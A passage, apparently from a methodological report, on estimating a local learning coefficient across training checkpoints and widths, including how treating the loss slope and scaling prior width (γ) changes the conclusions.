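At epoch 40, the value grew thirteenfold as the width grew eightfold, so there is no plateau from which to read a coefficient. The order of the later two checkpoints was more stable. The corrected variance rose between them in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width.

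That consistency does not show that the local coefficient rose. When Cai also subtracted the part of each loss change that a straight slope would predict, the average rise of 48 at a relative width of 1 became a fall of 65, with a standard deviation of 119 across networks. Because the result depends so strongly on how the slope is treated, Cai does not interpret the rise as a change in curvature or in a stationary coefficient.

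The experiment also shows that "shared settings" can mean two things. Cai scales the prior width with the typical size of the weights at each checkpoint, so the same relative width gives a different γ when the weights grow. Lau and colleagues keep γ itself fixed. Both conventions are defensible, but two points that are equally localized under one may not be under the other, so a comparison should report γ at each point.
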